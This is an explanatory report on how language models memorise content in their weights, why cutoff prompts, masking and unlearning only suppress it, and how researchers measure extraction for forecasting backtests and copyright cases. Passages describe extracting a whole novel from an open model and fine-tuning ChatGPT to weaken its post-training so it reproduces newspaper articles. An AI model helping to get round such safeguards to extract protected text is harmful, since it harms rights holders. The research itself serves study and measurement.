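# Memorised information in model weights, and why prompting or masking cannot reliably remove it

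## How a language model uses its weights, its prompt and its output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a large collection of documents, producing a set of numbers, the weights, which then determine how the program responds to what a user types (the prompt). Much of the collection reports past events, such as elections, share price movements, company results, wars and treaties. Some of this information is stored in the weights, and researchers call this memorisation when the weights store particular content and not just general patterns. Memorisation is usually useful, but it becomes a problem when someone wants the model to judge a past situation as a person would have judged it at the time, for example to test how well the model forecasts.

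In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model with a documented knowledge cutoff of January 2025. They told it to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It gave a probability of 1.00, and its written reasoning cited ratification by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which did not vote until March 2023. The probability alone would be weak evidence that the model used later knowledge, because 28 of the 30 members had already ratified Finland's accession by the end of 2022 and a careful forecaster might also have given a high probability.

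In this report, a model "knows" an outcome, such as how 2023 turned out, if its weights carry information about that outcome that can affect its output. In the NATO case, the instruction clearly did not stop such information from affecting the output, because of what the program does with a prompt.

### Tokens, probabilities and weights

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words in the current models of the AI company Anthropic and about 750,000 in its older ones, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a reference page for one of those models. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, write this as

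P_θ(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the w's are tokens and θ stands for the weights. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and computes again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The program normally picks each token partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature 0, the program essentially always picks the most probable token. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025), a study of what models recall about the economy, uses this setting to make its results as reproducible as possible. At any temperature, the model computes the probabilities before the program picks a token, and with some models a researcher can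 read them at that point.

Gao and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with a training cutoff of December 2023. They gave it Kodak's name and ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" also allowed. The day before, Kodak had announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and on the 29th the stock traded up by roughly 318%. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up" and less than 0.00001 on each of the other two answers. The prompt mentioned neither the loan nor the price rise, so this confidence must come from the weights. One case cannot show whether it reflects memory of that day or a general tendency to answer "up".

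A language model's weights are set by training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model goes through a collection of documents, and at each position its probabilities for the next token are compared with the token that actually follows. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, and 0.9 gives about 0.1. The training procedure then calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts them all very slightly. It repeats this over the whole collection, which for a leading model is very large. The training data for GPT-6 Astra contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according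 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses, for instance by training it further on selected examples.

This procedure does not separate text by date. The announcement of the Kodak loan, the next day's stories about the share price and later articles looking back on the episode all affect the same weights. Gao and colleagues stress the later articles because they connect the event to its outcome, which no document from the day itself could do. OpenAI says that its models do not store copies of their training data. That is fair if a copy means a file one could open, but it should not reassure anyone running a historical test, because training on an outcome can raise the probability of "up" without storing the outcome in a file.

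### What stays fixed while the model is in use

A model's weights normally stop changing after training. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that most providers version their models so that the weights do not change after release. Anyone can check this if the developer has published the weights. Typing into a chat window therefore teaches the model nothing lasting. If a chatbot seems to know this morning's news, usually a search tool has found an article and put its text into the prompt.

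There are exceptions, mostly in research. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates one part of the network while the model is running, and the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) covers several more that write information from use back into the system. These methods were designed to add new information, not to remove an old election result.

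Apart from random sampling, a language model's output depends only on its weights and its prompt, and either can contain information. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares the two experimentally. In one condition, the researchers train a fact into the weights and then ask a question whose text does not contain it. In the other, they leave the original model unchanged and put the fact in the prompt next to the question. Someone who wants the model not to know a fact can easily leave it out of the prompt, but a fact in the weights is present for every prompt, including one that tells the model to disregard it.

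Lopez-Lira and colleagues express the same point in notation, where I_t is everything known at a past date t and I_all is everything known by the end of training. The researcher wants an answer from a model with weights θ(I_t), which the same training procedure would have produced from I_t alone, but has a model with weights θ(I_all). Adding an instruction P to a task Q changes the input from Q to (Q, P) and may well change the answer, but it does not turn θ(I_all) into θ(I_t). Some wording of P might make the full model answer just as the earlier one would have, but the earlier model usually does not exist, so the researcher cannot compare their answers.

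### Three places to intervene

That leaves three places where one can do something: what goes in, the weights themselves, and what comes out.

The simplest measure applied to the input is a cutoff instruction, a prompt telling the model to answer as if it knew nothing after a stated date. Li and colleagues used one in the NATO question. Input masking replaces names, dates, places or figures before the text reaches the model, in the hope that it will not connect the passage with anything in its weights. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, lists less obvious variants, including adding deliberately mislabelled examples to the prompt and slightly distorting the numbers that represent the prompt as it enters the network.

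Developers can act on the weights by training a new model on a smaller collection of text or by modifying the existing model, which is called unlearning. The best-known unlearning technique, gradient ascent, reverses the training step on the unwanted text, changing the weights to make its tokens less probable. Other techniques train the model to reply "I don't know" to certain questions.

In output masking, a filter can check the finished answer and withhold it, or the system can lower the probabilities of certain tokens before the program picks one. Ren and colleagues treat the intermediate numbers that the network computes between prompt and answer as another place to intervene. Some methods in this category retrain a few layers, which changes the weights. Others switch off particular signals while the model is running. This report groups the second kind with output masking because they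 alter what the model emits without changing the weights.

Suppression stops content from showing in a model's outputs, while removal means that the weights no longer carry it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole analysis on this distinction, and argues that people who treat the two as interchangeable expect things from unlearning that it cannot deliver. Changing only the input or the output is suppression at best, because it leaves the weights the same, and removal requires changing them.

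Changing the weights does not guarantee removal either. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about an event has different weights, but may still contain the outcome. Ren and colleagues therefore class that technique as suppression, even though it can update every weight. Nor can anyone look up the outcome and delete it like a row in a database, because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, there is no clean way to locate a single training example in the weights. The dependable method is to remove the text from the training data and train again from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it is often prohibitively expensive for a large model. For work that requires a cutoff date, a version of this exists at small scale. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a model trained only on text available up to 1999, and reports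 that the restriction makes it less capable.

A model may still output information that has been removed from its weights. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. If developers deleted every document containing it and retrained the model, the model could still produce those digits from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. In forecasting, this kind of inference is not a defect. A model trained only on text up to the end of 2022 might have rated Finland's chances of joining NATO very highly, and that would have been a legitimate forecast.

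Whether suppression is good enough depends on its purpose. A company that wants to stop its chatbot from reciting a dangerous recipe cares mainly about what users can see, and a filter can look for the recipe. Someone testing forecasts has a harder problem, because the unwanted information may affect only a probability. The model might answer 0.95 where a model without the information would have answered 0.70, and that number contains no forbidden word for a filter to detect.

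### Cutoffs, as-of dates and backtests

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. That can take months or years, so researchers run backtests. They choose a past date, called the as-of date, ask about later events whose outcomes are already known, and score the answers immediately. The forecaster should use only what people knew by the as-of date. If later information influences its answers, the result has lookahead bias. For a language model, the date that matters most for this bias is the training cutoff. The training data contain nothing, or almost nothing, from after that date.

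Suppose a researcher wants to backtest GPT-6 Astra on a question about the first half of 2025. The first two dates below are made up for the example. The rest come from OpenAI's training data summary and its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | As-of date: the model should judge from here |
| 30 June 2025 | The outcome becomes known |
| 30 April 2026 | Knowledge cutoff that OpenAI states |
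| About May 2026 | OpenAI's web crawl for the training data ends |
| 6 August 2026 | Latest date for any of the training data |
| 3 September 2026 | Release |

The outcome was public for ten months before the stated cutoff, so the training data may well contain it and what people wrote about it afterwards. The researcher would have to move the question to the bottom of the table to get a test without this problem.

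The stated cutoff is more than three months earlier than the latest training data. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users how far they can rely on a model's knowledge, and don't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. Anthropic lists two dates for each model, a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and a training data cutoff. For Claude Fable 5.1, both are in June 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 said it had no record of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When the prompt said its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more strictly, counting from the release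 date, because a model can't learn anything new in its weights once they stop changing.

A prompt can still supply facts from after a model's training cutoff. Anthropic's chat product reportedly once included a line about Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration in the hidden text that precedes every conversation, while the model's training cutoff was November 2024.

### Scoring a forecast

Most of the studies of forecasting report the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

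(p − y)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question, whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a handy mark for having no information at all. Researchers average the score over many questions.

Some questions are easier than others, and this affects how low an honest score can go. Suppose that, given everything known on the as-of date, an event has a probability q of happening. A forecast of p then has an expected score of

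q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The best forecast sets p equal to the true probability q, and its average Brier score is q(1 − q). That is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.0475 for a 5% chance, so a forecaster can get a good average score on many rare events without much skill. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn against comparing Brier scores across sets of questions. A forecaster who has seen the outcome can score below this minimum, close to zero even on a coin toss.

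Gemini-2.5-Flash scored exactly zero, the best possible score, on the NATO question. Li and colleagues compared this with a similar question from after the model's cutoff, on whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. The model reasoned that about one country a month had been signing, calculated a 0.633 chance of at least one signature, and answered 0.67. No country signed, so it scored 0.45. Only the Artemis answer was a forecast, although it scored much worse.

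## What it means for a model to have memorised something

When Gemini-2.5-Flash answered the NATO question, it drew on a memorised outcome, not the wording of any particular article. Most research on memorisation focuses on wording, because anyone with the original text can check it. A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, has done much of this research with various co-authors.

*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives a definition meant for lawyers. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. Extraction is when a user intentionally gets the model to produce such a copy. Regurgitation is when the model produces one regardless of what the user intended, as when someone asks a chatbot about New York taxi loans and gets several paragraphs of a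 newspaper article. Memorisation happens before either of these, during training, and the weights may hold a great deal of memorised data that no user ever sees.

### Exact, probable and approximate copies

The standard test uses a 100-token passage from the training data. The tester prompts the model with the first 50 tokens and lets it continue by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), researchers generally accept 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the shortest match that is unlikely to be a coincidence.

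The test misses a lot. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, in which Meta's Llama 1 13B receives a prompt containing the words "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". The greedy continuation matches the novel except that it ends with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the test counts a failure. That continuation has a probability of 0.1477. The exact text has a probability of 0.1431, so ordinary random sampling would produce it about once in seven tries.

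Probabilistic extraction measures this probability directly, and a researcher can calculate it by running the passage through the model once. If the probability of success on one try is p, all of n independent tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance of getting the passage at least once is about 63%. Reaching 95% takes 299 tries. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) defines a passage as extractable if the chance of getting it within a chosen number of tries reaches a chosen level. The standard test is the special case with one try and a required chance of 100%.

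Even a small probability of generating a passage can be strong evidence that a model has memorised it. If each of a passage's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. Several of the studies below count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which for 50 tokens still requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token.

Near-verbatim extraction also accepts small differences. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues accept a continuation if at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements would turn it into the original. The near-verbatim probability is the sum of the probabilities of all such continuations, but there are too many to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing up to two of the 50 tokens allows more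 than a trillion variants. Estimating the sum by sampling can take around 100,000 samples per passage. The researchers instead use a search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, and add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. The search can miss variants, so the result is a minimum. For the Gatsby passage it is 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

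They applied all four combinations to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public:

| Passages extracted | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

On 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the model's cutoff, the rates stayed close to zero. This suggests that the looser criteria found four times as much memorised text with few false positives.

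The same study ran *The Great Gatsby* through Llama 2 70B and found 1,606 passages that counted as memorised only when near matches were included. The exact text of 1,289 of them had a probability of zero, even though the model had memorised them almost perfectly. The sampling method considers only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so one token outside that group rules out an exact match. A typical difference was a space after a dash.

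### Telling memory from general ability

A model can also produce text that was not in its training data. Cooper's simplest example is a prompt that quotes the opening sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and asks a chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot will do so, but it would repeat any other sentence too.

Counterfactual memorisation addresses this by asking what would change if an item had been left out of training. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition, which comes from Zhang and colleagues (2023). For an item x,

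mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

Both averages are taken over many models trained on random subsets of the data. If the models trained on a passage complete it correctly 90% of the time and the others do so 85% of the time, the score is only 0.05, and nearly all of the success is generalisation from patterns learned elsewhere. This is probably the clearest of the definitions, but it requires retraining, which *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as expensive and less practical.

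A cheaper substitute keeps the one model and changes the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare passages from the training data with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. They score N unseen passages and the passage in question by the same procedure, and calculate

(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

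With 99 unseen passages, a passage that ranks above all of them gets a p-value of 0.01. If the unseen passages are comparable to it, a passage the model had not seen would rank this high at most 1% of the time.

One test used OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from 2024, after the cutoff. When the model had to continue each passage for 10 tokens, it did so exactly for 7.54% of the earlier passages and 1.84% of the 2024 ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorisation. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that was in the training data after all.

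### Four hard cases

Researchers most easily misjudge memorisation when they count short stock phrases. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper Cooper criticises, reported that fine-tuned models (models given some further training) could reproduce up to 85–90% of certain books. Its headline measure counted any run of five words that appeared in both the book and one of the model's outputs. Cooper's invented example is "two cups on the table". For a book divided into 300 excerpts, the procedure generates 30,000 outputs, roughly 100 times as much text as the book itself. The prompts also contain detailed plot summaries that often share phrases with the book. Some of the 85–90% may well be memorised, but the measure cannot show how much. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction.

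A model can reproduce a long stock text from a document it was never trained on. Llama models can reproduce the copyright notice of a novel published after their training cutoff because they memorised much the same notice from many older books. Leaving any one of those books out of training would make almost no difference to whether the models could reproduce it.

A model can do arithmetic without having memorised the particular answer. It may assign a probability close to 1 to 7,782 as the answer to 4,817 + 2,965 even if that sum never occurred in its training data. The sum's counterfactual memorisation would then be zero, however high the probability. A researcher could look for memorised sums by checking whether the model does better on sums from its training data than on equally difficult sums outside it.

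The closing value of a share index is almost the reverse. The S&P 500 closed at 4,769.83 on 29 December 2023. That number is only a few tokens long, too short to count under the 50-token rule, but the rule exists because short phrases are usually predictable, and this number is not. Someone who knew only that the index stood between 4,700 and 4,800 would still have 10,000 values to choose from. An exact answer is strong evidence of memorisation, and a handful of them would be close to conclusive. An answer within 1% is much weaker evidence, because the model could produce it after memorising only the index's approximate level that winter.

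Extraction tests work least well for outcomes such as Finland's accession to NATO, because these appear in the training data in many different wordings. Suppose a model spreads its correct answer over 1,000 wordings, each with a probability of 0.09%. Their combined probability is 90%, but each one is below the 0.1% threshold, and most of them differ by more than five tokens. Every extraction test described above would miss the fact, although the model answers correctly nine times out of ten. A test of factual recall has to add up the probabilities of all correct answers, whatever their wording, and do so for several ways of asking the question.

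Leaving out one article about Finland would not help either, because hundreds of others report the same outcome. Each article could have a counterfactual score near zero even though the weights clearly contain the outcome. The counterfactual has to leave out every document that reports or implies the outcome. For a backtest, the result is again the model that Lopez-Lira and colleagues write as θ(I_t), trained only on what people knew at the time.

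### How much of a book the weights can hold

The largest of these extraction studies is *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues. They tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They drew 100 of the books at random and picked the other 100, which included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

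For each book they took a window of 100 tokens, calculated the probability of the second half given the first, moved the window forward by 10 characters and repeated this to the end. *The Great Gatsby* alone yields about 27,000 windows. They then worked out what share of the book's characters lay in at least one passage above a given probability:

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
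|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. Most of the 200 books resemble *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author is suing Meta, so an average over the whole collection hides the exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Model size does not fully explain how much is memorised. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba covered about 4% and 6%.

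These figures count separate passages, each of which needs its own prompt from the book. The researchers also tried to extract a whole book at once. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the six-token opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and fed its output back to it as the next prompt. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they inserted the next chapter heading. This produced all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

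The controls make it hard to explain this as luck. The researchers ran the same procedure on books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training cutoff. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In one of these novels, the most probable passage was 13 orders of magnitude below it.

### Why a failed test does not show absence

Extraction tests can show that a model has memorised something, but a failed extraction does not show that it hasn't. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights were the same both times, so testing only the shorter prompts would have missed most of the memorised text.

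Other memorised passages are impractical to extract because they would take too many tries. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author that could not have been in Llama 3.1 70B's training data. They excluded the later book's quotations from older works and used the probability of its most likely remaining passage as the threshold for memorisation. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 tries. A passage at the threshold has a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so generating it once would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second. Such a passage will never appear in a chat, but the model still assigns it a higher probability than any comparable passage it was not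 trained on.

Chatbots are even harder to test, because post-training makes them less likely to continue a passage from a book. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface to weaken this effect. The altered model then produced parts of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised in its original training.

For these reasons Cooper and his co-authors treat their extraction figures as lower bounds, and say that failing a test is not evidence against memorisation. Taken literally, the second claim is slightly too strong, because if a test nearly always found memorised content, a failure would be decent evidence that there was none. But one would have to know how often the test succeeds on content that is certainly in the weights, and comparing with unseen text doesn't measure this, since it only limits false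 positives.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

Copyright lawyers have argued about whether weights "contain" a memorised text. Copyright protects wording, not facts, so the answer would not settle whether a model contains a fact such as the result of an election. But to argue the question, each side has to explain what it means for something to be in the weights.

Cooper and Grimmelmann think that memorised text is in the model, in the sense that matters for US copyright law. They argue that if a short prompt produces a long passage, the passage must have come from the weights. They also point out that a model, unlike a neutral copying machine, is better at producing some texts than others, and that a developer can change what it memorises by training it differently. The opposing view is that weights hold only statistical patterns and that the copying happens when a user writes a suitable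 prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar argument when he mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, saying that one could find the day's lead article in a toothpick by measuring it in the right way.

The toothpick comparison fits *Harry Potter* poorly, because instructions for reading an article off a toothpick would have to contain the article, while the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D" contains almost nothing of the novel. The comparison fits better when a model produces a passage only once in 10²¹ tries, since only someone who already had the original could pick it out.

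Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to look at how a model behaves in practice. They think US law will probably treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They reason that weights store statistical relationships and that the output depends partly on chance, while copyright law has never had to decide whether something that might or might not produce a copy is itself a copy. They find this result unsatisfying as policy. Under this test, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would matter far more than the 68.5%. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented AI companies in several of these cases, as the article discloses. In The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026), he was unsure whether a model contains a book or holds instructions for making a copy on request.

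US courts have not yet ruled on the point, but a German court has. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided largely in favour of GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. It held that memorising song lyrics in a model is itself reproduction, and that the German exception for text and data mining does not cover it, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify specific data in the model. The court disagreed, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, because the model had produced the lyrics in response to simple requests, and the texts were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. According to the law firm CMS, the court held that the lyrics were reproduced even though they existed only as probability values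 spread over many parameters. The court left open how memorisation works in detail.

The evidence in the GEMA case was thinner than in the book study. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* describes outputs of 15 and 25 words for some songs and just over 70 for another. Only the longest exceeds the usual 37-word minimum. The shorter outputs could still be good evidence, since a line of a song may be much less predictable than ordinary prose, but showing that would require comparing them with lyrics the model had never seen. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

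In the same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The judge reasoned that a model that does not store or reproduce the photographs cannot be a copy of them, even if training on them shaped its weights. The Munich court reached the opposite result, but the two courts disagree less than this suggests, because the Munich court had found that the model in its case did reproduce the lyrics. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

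## How training stores content in weights and how it is recalled

The Munich court did not have to decide how song lyrics get into a model's weights. Researchers have answered much of that question by adding invented text to training data and measuring how the model's probabilities change.

### From one sentence to a change in the weights

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Finland joined NATO on 4 April 2023", and the model gives the last token a probability of 0.02. The error there is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. To adjust the weights, the training procedure calculates the gradient, which lists for every weight the rate at which the error would grow if that weight increased slightly. The update subtracts a small multiple of it:

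θ_new = θ_old − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step and is usually well below 0.001. Each update is also computed from a whole batch of text, often thousands of passages, so the sentence about Finland contributes only part of it, alongside recipes, computer code and football reports.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues measured how a single exposure to a passage affects a model. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and resumed training on its normal data. Every 100 steps they inserted a passage about a fictional subject, such as the fortieth government of Mars. After each step they measured the log probability of key phrases from the passage, in the original sentences and in reworded ones. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, some ten times in different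 paraphrases, and some only once.

Each exposure produced a clear jump in log probability. The jump took several steps to reach its peak, because the training procedure carries part of each update into the next. The log probability then fell as the model trained on other text. Gains accumulated over repeated exposures, although the model lost part of each gain before the next exposure.

The forgetting follows a simple curve. If R is the share of the gain that remains, then between steps t₁ and t₂ after the peak

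change in R ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁).

The model forgets as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For a model with 7 billion weights in the middle of its training, the decay rate a was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. Identical copies produced larger gains, but these faded faster, and the two groups were at a similar level after 2,000 steps. With paraphrases, the model also gained almost as much on reworded sentences as on the ones it had trained on.

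News reaches a model in much the same way as these paraphrases. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that news can carry an outcome into the weights even if the forecasting question itself never appears in the training data.

Extending the forgetting curve until R reaches zero gives the time after which an exposure leaves no trace. A model would never learn a fact that recurs at longer intervals than this, however long the training lasted. Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold. They extrapolated it from short runs, so its exact position is uncertain, but it plausibly explains why models know so little about obscure subjects. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with a billion weights, tested every 20,000 steps, also kept learning some facts and forgetting others over a full training run. It learned the largest share in the last interval,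 when the learning rate was lowest.

### What makes content stick

An early study by Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more of their training text when the model is larger, the text appears more often in the training data or the prompt is longer. Each relationship was roughly logarithmic. But texts that occur many times on the web may also be simpler than others, which would make them easier to predict regardless of repetition.

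In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this doubt by randomly choosing how often each text appeared. They trained matching models with and without a set of extra texts, which included book passages, biographies of invented people, and exam questions. Each text was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

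The table shows how well the researchers could tell inserted texts from similar ones they had left out, using only the model's error on each text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every inserted text had a lower error than every text left out. All the models in the table were trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies inserted | 8B model, biographies | 8B model, book passages | 1B model, biographies | 8B model without insertions, biographies |
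|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.486 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.516 |

The last column is the control, and it stays close to 0.5, as expected. In the other columns, the figures almost always rise with the number of copies, and the larger model needs fewer copies of a biography than the smaller one. A single copy has little visible effect here, partly because the test is too weak to detect it. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a question and its answer raised accuracy on three of the exams.

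With 16 copies of a biography in its training data, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. Another 8B model, trained on paraphrases of the biographies, did slightly worse when the prompt supplied every other detail (89% against 100%), but better when it gave only a name, at least for biographies with many repetitions. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier to recall from a short question. This is a problem for backtests, because forecasting questions are short and news reports describe the same events in varied wording.

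Paraphrased exam questions did not transfer in this way, and the models answered the original questions no better than by guessing. This may be due more to the models' limits than to the paraphrasing, since an 8B model trained on the same amount of ordinary text scored only 28% on that exam, where guessing gives 25%.

The same number of copies also left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. This fits the forgetting curve, since the copies were further apart in the larger corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 1,600 copies in 10 trillion, about the size of the corpora used to train today's leading models. Reports of Finland's accession must easily exceed that number, but reports of a small company's quarterly earnings may not. The number needed is probably lower, because leading models are far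 larger than Hubble's.

Models seem to recall famous subjects more easily mainly because so many documents mention them. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and obscure books equally often, the 1B model memorised both about equally well, and the 8B model memorised the popular ones only slightly better.

The researchers also varied when the copies appeared in the 1B model's training. If all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised the texts. If they all came in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. Hubble's corpus was in random order, so an article from 2012 could come later in training than one from 2022. An outcome's age therefore does not make it less likely to be memorised.

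### How much the weights can hold

A model might still be unable to store many outcomes if its weights had little capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training small models on random tokens. Random tokens contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

Each of their tokens came from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits of information per token, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of p, a compression program that uses the model needs −log₂ p bits to record it. At p = 0.5 that is 1 bit, so the model must already hold the other 10. For N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, the total is

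memorised bits = N × S × log₂ V − bits still needed with the model's help.

As the researchers added sequences, this total rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences of 64 tokens. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with twice as many digits raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

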